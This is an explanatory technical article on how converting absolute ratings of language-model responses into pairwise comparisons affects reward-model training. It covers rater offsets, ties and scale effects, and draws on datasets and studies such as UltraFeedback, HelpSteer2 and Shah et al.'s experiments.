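# What is lost and gained when absolute ratings are converted into pairwise comparisons

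## What happens when ratings are turned into comparisons?

A language model takes text from a user, the *prompt*, and produces text, the *response*. Almost any prompt can have good and bad responses, and developers who want more of the good ones need a *rater* to judge which those are. The rater is either a person following written guidelines or a second language model following similar instructions.

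A *rating* is a number that a rater assigns to one response on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. A *comparison* records only which of two responses to the same prompt was judged better. Developers can collect comparisons directly, by showing a rater two responses and asking for the better one, or they can *convert* existing ratings into comparisons by keeping only which response scored higher.

Converting ratings into comparisons is useful because raters differ in generosity. One rater's 3 may express the same opinion as another's 4, but both will usually rank the same response higher. However, a comparison leaves out how good either response was and how far apart they were, and it gives no information about responses to any other prompt.

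Many of these judgments are used to train *reward models*, which take a prompt and a response and return one number meant to reflect quality. Lambert describes the usual construction in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on training language models from human feedback. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a score. The reward model can score responses that no rater has read, and developers then train another language model to produce responses that score well.

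### Order, differences and levels

Ordinal information is information about order alone. The finishing positions in a race, for example, give the order of the runners but not the time between them. Cardinal information gives meaning to the numbers themselves, either to their differences only or to their levels as well. Someone who knows only that noon was ten degrees warmer than midnight knows the difference but not how warm it was at either time. A thermometer reading of 25 degrees at noon gives the level. Levels determine differences, and differences determine order, but nobody can work out differences from order alone, or levels from differences alone.

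A comparison is ordinal, so it records only which response is better. A rating is meant to be cardinal and to measure each response on a fixed scale, so that a 4 marks the same quality on a question about tax law as on a request for a poem. How well ratings achieve this depends partly on the instructions given to the rater. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used the language model GPT-4 as its rater and gave it a written description of every score from 1 to 5 to keep its standard from shifting.

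In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) hired people to rate responses from 0 to 4. They call these scores ordinal when they measure how well annotators agree, but their measure penalises a disagreement between 0 and 4 much more than one between 0 and 1, and they train a reward model to predict the scores themselves. Both choices assume that distances on the scale are meaningful. That assumption is harder to justify when scores from many people are pooled, and even *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), which argues for cardinal feedback, lists improper normalisation across raters as a hazard.

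### What a rating is made of

Suppose that a rater scores response A to some prompt. A simple model treats the rating as a sum of four terms:

rating(A) = prompt level + deviation(A) + rater offset + noise(A)

The *prompt level* is the average quality of the responses to that prompt, on a scale shared by all prompts. The *deviation* is how far response A is above or below that average. The *rater offset* is the constant amount by which this rater scores above or below other raters. The *noise* is whatever would change if the same rater scored the same response again on another day.

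Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a similar model in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, a mathematical study of reward learning. They write the expected reward as the sum of a term that depends on the prompt and the response and a term that depends only on the prompt, and they add zero-mean noise. They place no restriction on the prompt-only term. If a single rater scores all the responses to a prompt, that rater's offset is the same for all of them, so it is part of the prompt-only term, along with the prompt level.

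A rating of 2 may come from a poor response and an ordinary rater, or from a middling response and a severe rater. One rater's scores on one prompt aren't enough to separate the prompt level from the rater offset, because each shifts all the scores equally. Separating them requires more data, such as the same rater's scores on other prompts or other raters' scores on this one. An operation that removes the rater offset using only that rater's scores on that prompt also removes the prompt level.

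### The three steps

The conversion starts with a subtraction. Take the rating of B from the rating of A, and the terms that both ratings share drop out:

rating(A) − rating(B) = deviation(A) − deviation(B) + noise(A) − noise(B)

Taking the difference between two ratings cancels the prompt level and the rater offset. It leaves the *preference strength*, meaning how much better one response is than the other, plus the noise from both ratings. The offset cancels only if it is the same in both ratings, which is not always true of real raters.

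The next step keeps only the sign of the difference. A positive difference becomes "A beats B" and a negative one becomes "B beats A". This loses preference strength, because a four-point lead and a one-point lead produce the same record.

A format that records only a winner and a loser can't represent two responses with equal ratings, so the usual last step is to drop ties. This discards the information that the rater found the two responses equally good or equally bad.

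Each step in converting ratings to comparisons removes information. On a five-point scale, two ratings can combine in 25 ways. Subtracting one from the other leaves nine possible values, from −4 to 4. Keeping only the sign leaves three, and dropping ties leaves two. Ten of the original 25 combinations become "A beats B". From that result alone, we can infer little about either score except that A did not get a 1 and B did not get a 5.

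### Four prompts

In this example, one rater scores two responses, A and B, to each of four prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. The prompts ask for a drug dosage, a recipe, a code fix and an article summary. For simplicity, the prompt level is the average of the prompt's two ratings, and the rater's offset and the noise are zero.

| Prompt | Rating of A | Rating of B | Prompt level | Difference | Record after conversion |
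|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dosage | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | A beats B |
| Recipe | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 1 | A beats B |
| Code fix | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | A beats B |
| Summary | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | none |

Subtraction makes the dosage prompt and the recipe prompt identical. The difference is 1 for both, even though neither dosage answer is safe for a patient to follow and both recipes are good enough to cook from. The code prompt still stands out, with a difference of 4 between a fix that works and one that presumably does not. Keeping only the sign of each difference removes that distinction too, and the summary prompt drops out of the dataset because its two middling responses have the same rating.

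The conversion reduces eight ratings to three identical records. A dosage answer that scored 2 is recorded the same way as a recipe that scored 5, because each won its pair. The conversion also has the benefit of removing some differences in how generously raters score. A more generous rater who gave the dosage answers 3 and 2 would have produced the same record, as would a rater who gave the recipes 4 and 3.

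### Two ways to train on the result

The form of the data determines which training loss a developer can use. A loss is a formula that measures how badly a model's output fits one training example, and training adjusts the model to reduce the loss.

For comparisons the standard choice is the *Bradley-Terry loss*, which comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In that model every item has a hidden strength, and the probability that a judge prefers one item to another depends on the gap between their strengths. Write r(A) for the reward that the model returns for the winning response and r(B) for the reward of the losing one. The loss is

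−log σ( r(A) − r(B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. This loss takes a prompt, a winner and a loser as input, but no rating.

For ratings the usual choice is the *regression loss*, the squared distance between the reward and the rating:

( r(A) − rating(A) )²

It takes in a prompt, one response and that response's rating, and it needs no second response.

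If a reward model returns 2 and 1 for the dosage answers, the Bradley-Terry probability that A wins is σ(1), about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. A model that returned 12 and 11 would have the same Bradley-Terry loss, because the gap is still 1, but its regression loss would be 100 on each answer, compared with zero for the first model. The four prompts provide eight training examples for regression and three for Bradley-Terry, which gets none from the summary prompt.

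A developer need not carry out all three steps of the conversion. Lee and colleagues analyse a loss that stops after the subtraction. It penalises the squared difference between the gap in two responses' rewards and the gap in their ratings, so the model should learn a gap of 1 for the dosage answers, 4 for the code fixes and 0 for the summaries. This loss discards the prompt level and the rater offset but keeps preference strength and ties.

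### How public datasets do it

Lambert writes that when annotators supply scores, the most common practice is to reduce them to a chosen and a rejected response. Developers have used the size of the score difference to improve training, he adds, but no standard way of doing so has emerged. One reason developers convert ratings into pairs is to use direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. In its ordinary form, DPO accepts only pairs of a chosen and a rejected response.

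*UltraFeedback* became a widely used source of such pairs. Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts, drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 rate every response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For their main reward model, they averaged the four scores and built comparisons from the averages. Four responses allow six pairs per prompt, or 383,802 pairs, but they report 340,025; ties probably account for much of the gap. Their conversion kept more information than the full three steps would, because they used the score difference in the Bradley-Terry loss as a margin by which the winner's reward should exceed the loser's.

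Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, went further with the same ratings when they trained a small chat model with DPO. For each prompt, they chose the response with the highest mean score as the winner and one of the other three at random as the loser. They picked the loser at random, rather than taking the lowest-scored response, to encourage diversity and make the training task harder. Each resulting triple contains a prompt, a winner and a loser, but no scores. If four responses have scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1, the 5 may be paired with any of the others, and the triple does not record the size of the gap. The two remaining responses are left out of the data.

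Tunstall and colleagues' treatment of ties is less clear than the rule suggests. They describe the rejected response in one passage as a random lower-scoring one, and in another as a random one of the remaining three. Under the second description, a response that tied for the top score could be labelled as rejected, which would record the tie as a false preference instead of dropping it.

The choice of score varies as well. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) gives the same rule with GPT-4's overall score in place of the mean. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) mentions both versions but objects to converting the ratings at all, arguing that nobody has justified discarding the finer information. It proposes training on all the ratings with a regression loss instead.

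*HelpSteer2*, a dataset from NVIDIA, uses a simpler rule. Each of its 10,681 prompts has two responses, and at least three annotators scored each response on five attributes. To prepare the training portion for DPO, Wang and colleagues took the response with the higher helpfulness score as chosen and the other as rejected, and they discarded pairs with equal scores. This left 7,221 pairs from roughly 10,150 training prompts (95% of the data), so close to three in ten were removed as ties. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found a similar share in a follow-up, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where one response had the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of tasks and the other in 33.9%, leaving about 27% tied. The conversion to DPO pairs also discarded the scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

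The same project converted machine-generated ratings. After the first round of DPO, Wang and colleagues generated ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts and scored them with a reward model they had trained by regression on the human ratings. They paired the highest-scored and lowest-scored responses to each prompt. The next stage of training used only the order within each pair, although the reward model had scored the responses on an absolute scale.

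Researchers still build pairs from numbers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses the original *UltraFeedback* pairs as a baseline for newer ways of choosing which responses to pair. Lee and colleagues cite recent work on mathematical reasoning that turns a search procedure's numerical value estimates into high-low pairs and trains on them with a Bradley-Terry loss. They also cite similar pairwise training in essay scoring and speech-quality assessment. They stress that pairing in these cases is the designer's choice, not a property of the feedback.

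How much that choice helps depends on how the ratings were collected. *HelpSteer2* used about 1,000 annotators, who may well have differed in leniency. *UltraFeedback* used one rater, GPT-4, which scored all four responses to a prompt in a single pass, so there were no differences in leniency between raters for the subtraction to remove. At most, it could cancel a drift in GPT-4's standard from one prompt to the next.

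## Which rating errors does the conversion cancel?

A rater offset of any size cancels exactly if it is the same for both responses in a pair. Any number of raters can therefore score different prompts without their offsets affecting the comparisons, as long as the same person scores both responses in each pair.

A rater's severity can change from prompt to prompt. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) compared the severity of human raters, a machine-learning model and a large language model across several scenarios. The language model was the most lenient and the machine-learning model the strictest. In one of the two tasks, the human raters' severity also shifted between scenarios. If we treat each scenario as a prompt, the shift still cancels, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. It would cause more trouble for a developer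 who estimated one offset per rater and subtracted it from all of that rater's scores.

### Scales that stretch and bend

Raters differ by more than a constant offset. One may spread scores over the whole scale while another puts nearly everything between 3 and 4. A rater's score can be written as f(x), where x is the rater's opinion of a response's quality. If f(x) = x + c, subtracting one of the rater's scores from another cancels the offset c. If f(x) = 2x, the difference is twice as large as it should be.

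The sign of the gap between two ratings is more robust than its size. If a rater reports f(x) for an item of quality x, any strictly increasing f preserves the order of A and B. For example, a rater who squares every quality turns 1, 2 and 3 into scores of 1, 4 and 9. The two equal gaps become 3 and 5, but the order stays the same. Discarding preference strength therefore protects against increasing distortions even when nobody knows their shape, which subtraction alone does not do.

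Converting ratings into pairwise comparisons doesn't protect against noise. If a rater uses only a narrow range of the scale, the gaps between their scores are small, and day-to-day variation reverses small gaps more often than large ones.

Raters need to be consistent for the conversion to work, but they don't have to agree on the numbers. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) makes the same point about a statistical model that estimates each rater's severity. Under that model, raters of very different severity should give different ratings to the same comment, and the important thing is that each rater interprets the questions consistently.

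Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, converted ratings into comparisons to build a dataset of psychiatric decisions. Eight clinicians rated five possible answers to each of 57 questions about triage and documentation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Any two answers that the same clinician scored differently became a comparison, and equal scores produced none. The researchers write that comparisons eliminate each annotator's numerical biases within a question because they have no scale.

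Lamparth and colleagues also doubt that leniency is only an error. They think most of the variation in how many answers experts accept as valid reflects real differences in clinical judgment. They gave each clinician two extra parameters in their Bradley-Terry model, partly to capture how sharply that clinician separates the options. But parameters fitted to comparisons can't recover how high the scores were. A clinician who gives the five answers 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 produces the same ten comparisons as one who gives them 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10, although the first may consider all five acceptable and the second almost none.

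### Floors, ceilings and coarse scales

On a scale of 1 to 5, even a severe rater can't score below 1. Suppose a second rater scores the four prompts from the earlier example. This rater has the same opinions as the first but scores one point lower wherever the scale allows. The table gives the scores of A and B, in that order, for every way of dividing the work between the two raters.

| Prompt | First rater scores both | Second rater scores both | First scores A, second scores B | Second scores A, first scores B |
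|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dosage | 2, 1: A beats B | 1, 1: none | 2, 1: A beats B | 1, 1: none |
| Recipe | 5, 4: A beats B | 4, 3: A beats B | 5, 3: A beats B | 4, 4: none |
| Code fix | 5, 1: A beats B | 4, 1: A beats B | 5, 1: A beats B | 4, 1: A beats B |
| Summary | 3, 3: none | 2, 2: none | 3, 2: A beats B | 2, 3: B beats A |

When the second rater scores both responses, the recipe and code fix comparisons produce the same records as before. The gap between the code fixes shrinks from 4 to 3, because the worse one already had the lowest possible score, but the better one still scores higher. The dosage comparison is lost. The second rater still thinks that A is the less dangerous answer, but both answers get a 1 and the conversion drops ties.

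The top of the scale has the same effect. A rater one point more generous than the first would give both recipes a 5, and the comparison would be lost to a tie. Severe raters therefore lose comparisons between poor responses and lenient raters lose comparisons between good ones, so an offset that should have cancelled still affects which pairs enter the dataset.

Coarse scales have a similar effect in the middle of the range. Suppose two responses have qualities of 2.4 and 1.6. A rater who rounds to the nearest whole number gives both a 2, which is a tie. A rater who is half a point stricter judges them to be 1.9 and 1.1, rounds these to 2 and 1, and produces a comparison. Floors, ceilings and rounding can turn a rater's preference into a tie but can't reverse it, since the response the rater thinks is better never gets the lower score.

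### When different raters score the two responses

If one rater scores A and another scores B, the offsets no longer cancel:

rating(A) − rating(B) = deviation(A) − deviation(B) + offset of A's rater − offset of B's rater + noise

When different raters score the two responses, the comparison is wrong if the difference between their offsets cancels or reverses the better response's true lead. In the last column of the table, the stricter rater scores the better recipe and the more generous rater scores the worse one, so both get a 4 and the result is a false tie. The two summaries are equally good, so having different raters score them creates a false preference for the one scored by the more generous rater. The code fixes are ranked correctly whichever rater scores which, because the better fix's lead is larger than the one-point offset.

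Many projects average the scores of a panel. If the same people score both responses, the average of their offsets is the same on each side and cancels. If the panels only partly overlap, part of the offset remains. For example, if two panels of three share two members, and the third member of one is a point stricter than the third member of the other, the averages differ by a third of a point for reasons unrelated to quality. That is enough to decide a close pair, and because averages tie less often than whole numbers, the pair usually ends up in the dataset.

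Even when the same raters score both responses, averaging their scores can produce a questionable winner if they use the scale differently. Suppose three raters give A scores of 4, 4 and 1, and give B scores of 3, 3 and 5. Two of the three prefer A, but B has the higher average because the third rater uses the extremes. Converting each rater's scores to a preference and then taking a majority vote makes A the winner. Averaging first makes the rater with the widest range count most. That may be right if the third rater feels more strongly, but a difference in scale use would produce the same numbers.

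The simplest remedy is to have the same rater score every response to a prompt. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) calls this design *pseudo-side-by-side* when the responses are different systems' translations of the same input. According to *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One* (2024), that earlier work found the design crucial for getting the same result when an evaluation is repeated. The later paper reports that an automatic translation metric specialised to a particular test set also becomes specialised to the particular rater.

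AI raters need the same care, because each model, and each version of a model, is in effect a different rater. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models scored 977 Portuguese school essays from 0 to 1,000. The models' scores correlated about equally well with human scores (between 0.47 and 0.56), but the most lenient and most severe models were 219 points apart. On a 1-to-5 scale, that difference would be nearly 0.9 points, close to the gap between the two raters in the example. Replacing one version of a model with another shifted scores by up to 133 points. A developer who adds a new response to an old prompt and scores it with an updated model may therefore have a pair scored by two different raters without noticing.

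### Errors that belong to one response

Some errors depend on the response being rated, and the conversion cancels them only when they affect both responses equally. If a rater gives long answers an extra point, the point stays in the difference unless both answers are long. The same is true of *halo*, the tendency of a general impression to affect scores for separate qualities. Sunkavalli found that asking a model to score each quality in a separate call halved the halo effect.

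Conversion can make an error that attaches to one response more serious. Suppose the first rater gives summary A a 4 instead of a 3 because it is longer. Under a regression loss, this is a one-point error on one response. After conversion it becomes "A beats B", the same record as when the working code fix beats the broken one. These errors matter most when the responses are close in quality; an extra point for length would not change the code record, even if the broken fix were the longer one.

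The order of presentation can cause the same problem, because a rater who has just read an excellent answer may rate the next one more harshly. Scoring all the responses to a prompt in one pass, as GPT-4 did for *UltraFeedback*, makes this error possible. Lamparth and colleagues randomised both the order of the answers and the starting position of each rating slider. Randomising keeps the error from favouring the same kind of response throughout the dataset, though it doesn't correct individual pairs.

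### How differently experts use a scale

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin et al., 2026) measured how much experts differ when they rate the same things. Its dataset, PPAINT, covers 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with a separate panel of five experts for each category. The experts first rated every painting from 1 to 5 on five aesthetic dimensions. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of paintings on the same dimensions, choosing a winner or a tie.

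Although the experts could consult reference paintings for the levels of the scale throughout the rating phase, their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Some of that spread may come from the paintings, since the three panels saw different ones. The share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. At 81%, at least about a third of an expert's pairs must be tied, compared with about a fifth for a rater who used all five scores equally.

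The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Zhao and colleagues ranked the paintings separately for each expert under each method and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when the rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical. W averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

Ties are a more likely cause of this gap than the cancelled offsets, since 50 paintings have to share five possible scores. Offsets can't affect W under either method, because adding a point to all of one expert's scores leaves that expert's ranking unchanged. The preference rankings also took far more work. Each expert made 612 comparisons per dimension but gave only 50 ratings, and the comparisons took about 108 expert-hours in total, compared with 7 for the ratings.

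The experts also stated these preferences directly, so PPAINT's main result compares two ways of asking and does not test the conversion. In a further analysis that comes closer to such a test, Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's ratings into wins, losses and ties on the same 612 pairs. They used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, to measure agreement among the experts. Kappa was 0.306 for the converted ratings and 0.373 for the direct preferences. The conversion removes any constant offset in an expert's ratings, so the remaining disagreement must come from something else, such as coarse scores, noise or real differences of taste. This analysis does not show whether the converted comparisons match the ones that the same experts make directly.

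### Can anything except order be trusted?

A common argument for keeping only the order of ratings starts from the premise that nobody knows how a particular rater turns opinions into numbers. Statistical corrections usually assume a simple form, such as an offset or an offset and a slope, and fitting even those takes more ratings per person than many projects collect. Order is the only information that every increasing scale preserves, so a method that has to work for any set of raters should use only order.

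Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, describe this as a widespread belief and set out to refute it. They accept that the corrections often fail, and quote the programme chair of a 2012 machine-learning conference who tried normalising reviewers' scores and found it "significantly harmful". They also allow each rater's scale to be any strictly increasing function, even one chosen by an adversary. But they argue that even then the scores contain useful information beyond their order.

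The simplest case has two items and two raters. Each rater scores one item, and a coin toss decides who gets which. Neither rater has seen both items, so there is no ranking to use, and a method that relies on rankings can only guess which item is better, which makes it right half the time.

Choosing the item with the higher score isn't reliably better than guessing. Suppose both items have qualities between 0 and 1, and one rater reports quality accurately while the other adds 1. The generous rater's item always gets the higher score, so the rule is right only when that rater is randomly assigned the better item. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule beats guessing in every case. A fixed rule that picks the lower score for some pairs of scores also fails, because both raters might be accurate.

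Their solution is to follow the scores only some of the time. If the scores are y₁ and y₂, the method picks the higher-scored item with probability

( 1 + w(|y₁ − y₂|) ) / 2

and otherwise picks the other one. The function w can be any strictly increasing function that starts at 0 or above and stays below 1, such as w(d) = d / (1 + d). With that choice, a gap of 0 gives an even chance, a gap of 1 gives a 75% chance of picking the higher-scored item, and a gap of 3 gives 87.5%.

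To see why this works, suppose that item 1 is better, and write f and g for the two raters' scales. Depending on the coin toss, item 1 leads by either f(x₁) − g(x₂) or g(x₁) − f(x₂). Add the two possible leads together and rearrange:

[ f(x₁) − f(x₂) ] + [ g(x₁) − g(x₂) ] > 0

Both brackets are positive because both scales are increasing. One of the two leads may still be negative, meaning that the wrong item scored higher, but the other lead must then be positive and larger in size. The method is more likely to choose the higher-scored item when the gap is large, so it is right more often than wrong, whatever the scales are.

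The first rater would score recipes A and B 5 and 4, and a third rater, two points stricter, would score them 3 and 2. If the first rater gets A, the scores are 5 and 2, and the method picks A with probability 87.5%. If the third rater gets A, the scores are 3 and 4, and the method picks A with probability 25%. On average, the method is right 56.25% of the time, compared with 50% for always choosing the higher score.

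The result depends on the random assignment. If strict raters systematically received the better items, the two leads would no longer be equally likely and the argument would fail. Each rater's scale also has to depend on quality alone, so the theorem doesn't cover raters who give longer items higher scores. Wang and Shah show that the advantage remains when every score includes independent random noise from the same distribution. On a scale with a limited number of scores, however, the advantage can disappear, because the method has to guess when both items receive a 1.

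The guarantee also means that the method makes more errors than choosing the higher score when raters do share a scale. In a simulation with w(d) = d / (1 + d), the method made about 25% fewer errors than guessing when both raters were accurate, while choosing the higher score would have produced none. When one rater added a point to every score, the method made about 9% fewer errors than guessing.

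Wang and Shah extend the method to rankings of many items, where each rater scores a pair. It starts from a ranking that agrees with how each rater ordered their pair. When these comparisons don't determine the order of two neighbouring items, it uses scores from different raters to decide whether to swap them. If every true ranking is equally likely beforehand, this recovers the full ranking more often than any method that uses only the comparisons.

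The method never overturns an order that came from one rater's scores. If one rater scored both responses without noise or ties, the higher score already identifies the better response, and the theorem gives no reason to keep the scores for ordering that pair. The method's gains come from pairs that no single rater has ordered. For those pairs, keeping only each rater's own rankings discards usable evidence, and picking the response with the higher score may be no better than tossing a coin.

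## Are comparisons computed from ratings the same as comparisons people make directly?

A comparison computed from two ratings contains no information about the responses beyond what the ratings contain. This follows from the *data processing inequality*, the rule in information theory that no calculation on a set of data can add information about whatever produced the data.

The rule limits the best possible use of the data, which developers don't always achieve. Training on raw ratings from many raters while ignoring their offsets may well produce a worse reward model than converting the ratings to comparisons first. But a developer who handles the offsets properly can do at least as well with the ratings, because converting them is always an option.

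People can choose between two responses without having rated either. Their choice is a new measurement with its own errors, which may be smaller or larger than the errors in ratings, so asking for ratings is not necessarily as good as asking for comparisons. For example, someone lifting two suitcases can often tell which is heavier without being able to guess the weight of either.

### Two noisy ratings or one noisy comparison

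Suppose response A is one point better than response B, and a rater's scores vary around their true opinion with a standard deviation of one point. A comparison computed from two separate ratings contains the noise from both, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.41 points, and B comes out ahead 24% of the time. If the rater compares the responses directly, and the noise in that single judgment has a standard deviation of one point, B comes out ahead only 16% of the time.

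Direct comparisons may not be this accurate. Comparing two long responses may be harder than rating one, and the noise could then exceed 1.41 points. Only an experiment can determine which method is noisier for a given task.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven such experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They randomly assigned the 100 workers in each experiment to one of two versions of a task. One version asked for a number for each item, and the other showed the items in pairs and asked which had the larger number.

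Five of the tasks had correct answers. Workers estimated how much of a box a circle filled, people's ages from photographs, distances between American cities, the number of misspelled words in a paragraph, and the frequency of a piano note. The other two, rating product taglines and the relevance of image search results, had no correct answers, so the researchers measured how often workers disagreed with each other.

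The researchers converted the numerical answers into comparisons and counted each tie as half an error. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives a longer account of the seven experiments and revises some of the figures. The table shows the error rates from both accounts.

| Task | Direct, 2014 | Converted, 2014 | Direct, 2015 | Converted, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
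| Ages | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| City distances | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% |
| Misspelled words | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
| Piano notes | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% |
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% |
| Search relevance | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% |

In the 2014 figures, direct comparisons had fewer errors than comparisons computed from ratings on every task. In the revised figures, they still had fewer errors on six of the seven tasks, but the difference was large only for circles and piano notes. With about 50 workers per version, chance could explain most of the other differences. Taglines and search results are the two tasks most like rating a language model's responses, and in the revised figures direct comparisons had fewer errors on one and more on the other.

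In both accounts, workers also finished the comparison version of every task faster, with median times of 31 seconds against 70 for ages and 251 against 342 for taglines. Shah and colleagues think the results differ because people don't compare two items by first scoring each one and then checking which score is higher.

### How much noise is too much?

A comparison may contain fewer errors than a rating and still be less useful, because it records only a winner. To weigh these effects, Shah and colleagues used two simple models. In the first, a rating is the item's true quality plus random noise with standard deviation *s*. In the second, which goes back to work by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927, a comparison is the sign of

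quality(A) − quality(B) + noise

where the noise has standard deviation *t*. The Thurstone model is a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model and differs mainly in the shape of the noise, which is Gaussian.

They then asked how accurately the best possible method could estimate the qualities of *d* items from *n* measurements, if the true qualities were as hard to estimate as possible. Statisticians call the resulting error the *minimax risk*. With the measurements spread evenly, the average squared error per item is *ds*²/*n* for ratings. For comparisons, it lies between

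0.0008κ · *dt*²/*n* and (5/κ²) · *dt*²/*n*, where κ = Φ(2*B*/*t*) · (1 − Φ(2*B*/*t*))

Here *B* is the furthest any item's quality can be from the average, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The factor *d*/*n* appears in every expression, so it doesn't affect the choice between the two methods. Comparing is certain to be better when *s*² is greater than (5/κ²)*t*², and scoring is certain to be better when *s*² is less than 0.0008κ*t*².

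These conditions are too loose to settle most real cases. κ is at most a quarter, so the first condition holds only if ratings are at least nine times as noisy as comparisons, and the second only if comparisons are at least 70 times as noisy as ratings. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* leaves the exact boundary to future work.

For items of nearly equal quality, a standard large-sample approximation gives a more useful boundary, with comparing better than rating when *t* is less than about 1.13 times *s*. A comparison computed from two independent ratings has noise of 1.41 times *s*, so it is worse than the ratings themselves, as the data processing inequality requires. A direct comparison can be better or worse than rating, depending on its noise.

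Comparisons are less useful for measuring large gaps. If every worker prefers A to B, the results show the order but not whether the gap is large or enormous.

Shah and colleagues also fitted both models to real answers from three of their tasks, without converting the numerical answers into comparisons. They used five randomly chosen workers from each version and repeated this 100 times. The comparisons produced better rankings on all three tasks. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one, was 0.55 for comparisons and 0.09 for numerical answers on city distances, 0.51 and 0.30 on piano notes, and 0.28 and 0.13 on misspelled words.

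The results for ratings of city distances are surprisingly poor, given that workers put about 80% of pairs in the right order in the revised figures. Averaging may be the cause, because one worker's wild guess can outweigh four sensible answers.

Comparisons had less of an advantage in estimating the quantities themselves. Their squared error was about half that of ratings for city distances, slightly lower for piano notes and slightly higher for misspelled words. The researchers rescaled every set of estimates, and the true answers, to run from −1 to 1 before measuring these errors. This rescaling supplied the level and scale that comparisons lack, so the test doesn't show that comparisons can recover them.

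### When the same people do both

Each of these workers did only one version of a task, so the experiments can't show whether a person's ratings agree with that person's own choices. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and choices from the same annotators. Each annotator saw a prompt with two responses, rated both, and then chose one as slightly better, better or much better. Annotators couldn't choose a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

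Three to five annotators worked on each task. The researchers averaged the three most similar preferences and rounded the result to a whole number, so a task could still end up with an overall preference of zero if the annotators disagreed.

The gap in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the overall preference. The design encourages this high agreement, since someone who has just given A a 4 and B a 2 is unlikely to choose B a moment later. Averaging also removed much of the noise, and the researchers discarded the 10% of tasks on which even the three most similar preferences were far apart. Before this processing, the annotators agreed only moderately about preferences (weighted kappa of 0.49).

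Ratings and direct comparisons differ most when the ratings are equal. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators preferred one response overall. About 27% of all tasks had equal ratings, so converting the ratings would discard a stated preference in roughly 12% of tasks. In another 7.4% of tasks, the ratings differed but annotators had no overall preference. Wang and colleagues conclude that direct comparison can separate responses more finely than a five-point scale.

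Some of the preferences between equally rated responses are probably due to chance. Suppose two responses are equally good and each annotator, unable to report a tie, picks one at random as slightly better. Three annotators all pick the same response 25% of the time. With four annotators, at least three agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three always agree. Keeping only the three most similar answers makes each of these cases look like a consistent preference. The 45.5% figure therefore doesn't show how often annotators saw a real difference that their ratings didn't reflect.

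Wang and colleagues wanted direct preferences partly because their early experiments had found converted ratings "comparatively lackluster" for training Bradley-Terry models. They give no numbers for those experiments, so it is hard to know how much worse the converted ratings were. They suggest that people who rate responses individually have different expectations from people who rank them, and may be content to give two responses a 3 each.

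### Do most ratings and comparisons really disagree?

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reported a much larger mismatch. The researchers had 13 people rate single responses from 1 to 7 and another 13 compare pairs of the same responses, with "equal" as an allowed answer. Four people judged each item in each format, and the researchers combined three of the four answers. They also collected both kinds of judgment from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo. The converted ratings disagreed with the direct comparisons on 59% of 500 pairs for people and 58% of 42,000 pairs for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

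These figures count a tie in one format and a winner in the other as a disagreement. Separating the ties gives a different picture:

| Converted ratings and direct comparisons | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in only one | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreement between comparisons computed from ratings and direct comparisons comes from ties. Some of GPT-3.5-Turbo's ties are artificial, because the researchers recorded "equal" whenever it changed its answer after they swapped the order of the responses. But even among pairs that have a winner in both formats, the two formats pick opposite winners about 34% of the time for people and about 38% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

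Ordinary disagreement between annotators could explain much of this. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth person's comparisons with the combined answers of the other three and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one of the two was a tie. With the same half credit, the human figures in the table show 63% agreement between ratings and comparisons, so changing the format made about as much difference as changing the annotator.

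The two percentages aren't strictly comparable. Combined answers from two groups of three should agree more often than one person agrees with a group, so the format probably has some effect of its own.

One possible reason that ratings and direct comparisons disagree is that people look for different things in each. In one example, people comparing two responses preferred the denser one, while people rating it marked it down for density and for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite, that denser responses get higher ratings, so the evidence for any particular difference in criteria is weak.

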